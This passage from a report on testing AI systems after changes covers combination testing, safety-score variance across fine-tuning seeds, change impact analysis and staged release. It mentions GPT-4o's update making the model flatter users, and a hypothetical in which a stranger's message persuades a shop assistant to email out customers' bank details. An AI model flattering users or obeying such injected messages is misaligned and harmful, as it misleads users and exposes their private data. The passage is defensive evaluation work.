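Engineers can also look for interactions by running the system instead of reasoning about it. In *combination testing*, they choose a small set of tests that covers every pair of settings, or every group of three. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but 6 well-chosen tests cover every pair and 13 cover every group of three.

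Two sets of tests can cover the same pairs of settings but reveal different faults. For example, a system might have three functions that can run in pairs but overload the power supply when all three run at once. One set of four tests runs each pair together and has one test with everything off. Another runs all three together and each one alone. Both sets cover all four on-off settings of every pair, but only the second reveals the overload. Testers should therefore include the configuration that customers will use, with everything switched on.

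How many conditions engineers need to check together depends on how many must coincide to trigger a fault. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and his colleagues Wallace and Gallo examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single condition was enough to trigger 29 to 68 percent of the faults, depending on the system. One or two conditions were enough for 70 to 97 percent, and three or fewer for 89 to 99 percent. No fault needed more than six conditions.

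These results are good evidence for combination testing of ordinary software because they come from real faults. They do not cover unreported faults, which may need rarer combinations to trigger them. Testers also have to recognise a wrong result. Testing the drone with a parcel would reveal the battery problem only if the flight was long enough.

There is little reason to expect the same percentages for learned systems. Ordinary programs often decide by checking a few conditions at a time, whereas a language model's reply can depend on every word in a long conversation. Testers cannot list all the relevant conditions in a conversation, so they cannot know that they have covered every pair.

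The method is still useful for the settings around a model, such as its tools, its memory and the sections of its system prompt. OpenAI could cover every pair of the three changes in its GPT-4o update with four versions, one with all three changes and three with one change each. If only the version with all three flattered users, OpenAI would know that the changes had interacted, but not whether two of them were enough to cause the flattery.

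Each version would also need many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in 2 percent of runs, testers need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers learn very little about a language model from one successful run per combination, though that may be enough for a predictable program.

### Why engineers find change impact analysis hard

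Most of these methods assume that someone already knows which parts a change affects. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reports interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India about identifying those parts. The engineers worked on an industrial control system that dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before making a change, developers had to fill in a form about the files, requirements, documents and tests it would affect.

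The engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on these analyses. Their estimates for a typical analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because some included understanding the problem and others counted only filling in the form. Developers could also reuse parts of an analysis when they corrected the same fault in several versions. One said that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste".

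The most common general complaint was that developers did not always see why the forms were necessary. Senior engineers also mentioned information overload. In the past, they had to track down colleagues to learn how parts depended on each other, and did not always get an answer.

More specific problems concerned a change's effects outside the code. Some developers found it hard to choose which tests to repeat, and one explained that the difficult ones were those affected indirectly, where a new interaction is likely to appear. Others struggled to identify the affected requirements and documents. Nobody named finding the affected code as a major challenge, although the programmers who modified Patriot's clock software apparently missed several places in the code.

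One developer could not tell whether his answers were right: "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge." Without feedback, engineers cannot learn which kinds of effects they tend to overlook. A company could provide this feedback by comparing old analyses with the faults that later appeared.

The company also analysed new functions in larger groups than repairs. During early development, it bundled new work into large items and did one comprehensive analysis for each. It analysed each correction separately only after the code was complete. One broad analysis may be better for seeing how functions fit together, but it can also hide a small change to an existing function.

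These are the views of 14 people working on one product, and Borg and colleagues did not measure how many effects the engineers missed. The findings still suggest that people will not find interactions just by filling in a form if they have too little information or see no point in the form.

### How reliable safety scores are

Developers of AI models can repeat their safety tests after each change and compare the new scores with the old ones. This works only if the scores are stable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues examined how much the scores vary when nothing important has changed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, June 2025).

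The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on harmless questions and answers. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that controls randomness in training. They saved 150 versions and tested them on 440 harmful requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfils.

In the most extreme case, versions of Llama trained on the same data with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Scores also varied when a single version was tested several times, and the fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. An operator who trained and tested each version once could easily mistake random variation for the effect of an added mission.

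How researchers run the test also matters. Llama's average score was higher when they sampled its words more randomly, but the ranges overlapped so much that someone with only one trained version might have concluded the opposite. Mistral's scores showed no clear effect. A model can also fulfil a request without doing much harm. When asked for insults, one model wrote a harmless sentence about the economy and the other wrote a list of abuse, but both replies counted the same.

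The harmfulness of the two open models did rise substantially every time the researchers fine-tuned them on new answers. It rose much less when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content seems to matter more than the training process. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to safeguards in the company's training service.

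An operator deciding whether to release a particular model can test that model several times, because customers will never use the versions that other seeds might have produced. To learn whether the new training data caused a change, the operator needs several training runs with those data and several without.

Operators should also compare individual answers, not just total scores, because equal totals can hide an interaction. Suppose the old and new versions each fulfil 44 of the 440 harmful requests, but the new version fulfils 20 that the old one refused and no longer fulfils 20 others. If the 20 newly fulfilled requests all involve the refund tool, the operator has found a likely interaction. Repeating those requests would show whether the change is real. This comparison works only if the test includes requests that involve both the old mission and the new one.

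### Staged release, expert checks and limits on permissions

In a *staged release*, an operator gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but a small trial can easily miss rare problems. If an interaction causes harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 conversations. Someone also has to recognise the harm, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it.

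Experts can notice problems that no score covers, as some of OpenAI's testers did before that launch. They only have time to read some of the conversations, so it matters which ones they read. If complaints and refunds come up together in 1 percent of a shop's conversations, an expert who reads 200 at random will see about two that involve both. If the operator selects for conversations that involve both, all 200 will be relevant. But the operator will only do this if it already suspects that the two functions interact, so it makes sense to keep some of the sample random.

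The case for staged release and expert checks comes mostly from common sense and experience with individual launches. Nobody seems to have deliberately introduced known interactions into an AI product and measured how many each method catches.

An operator can also forbid risky combinations of permissions without finding every way they could interact. For example, the shop's assistant might be able to read messages from strangers, look up customers' bank details and send email. Each permission has a legitimate use, but with all three, a stranger could write a message that persuades the assistant to email him the bank details. The shop could allow any two of the three in one conversation and require a person's approval for the third.

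Such a limit is easier to check than a model's judgement because ordinary software can enforce it, as with the block on forbidden transfers in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank. But the limit protects only against combinations someone has thought of. It also fails if the shop splits the permissions between two assistants that can message each other.
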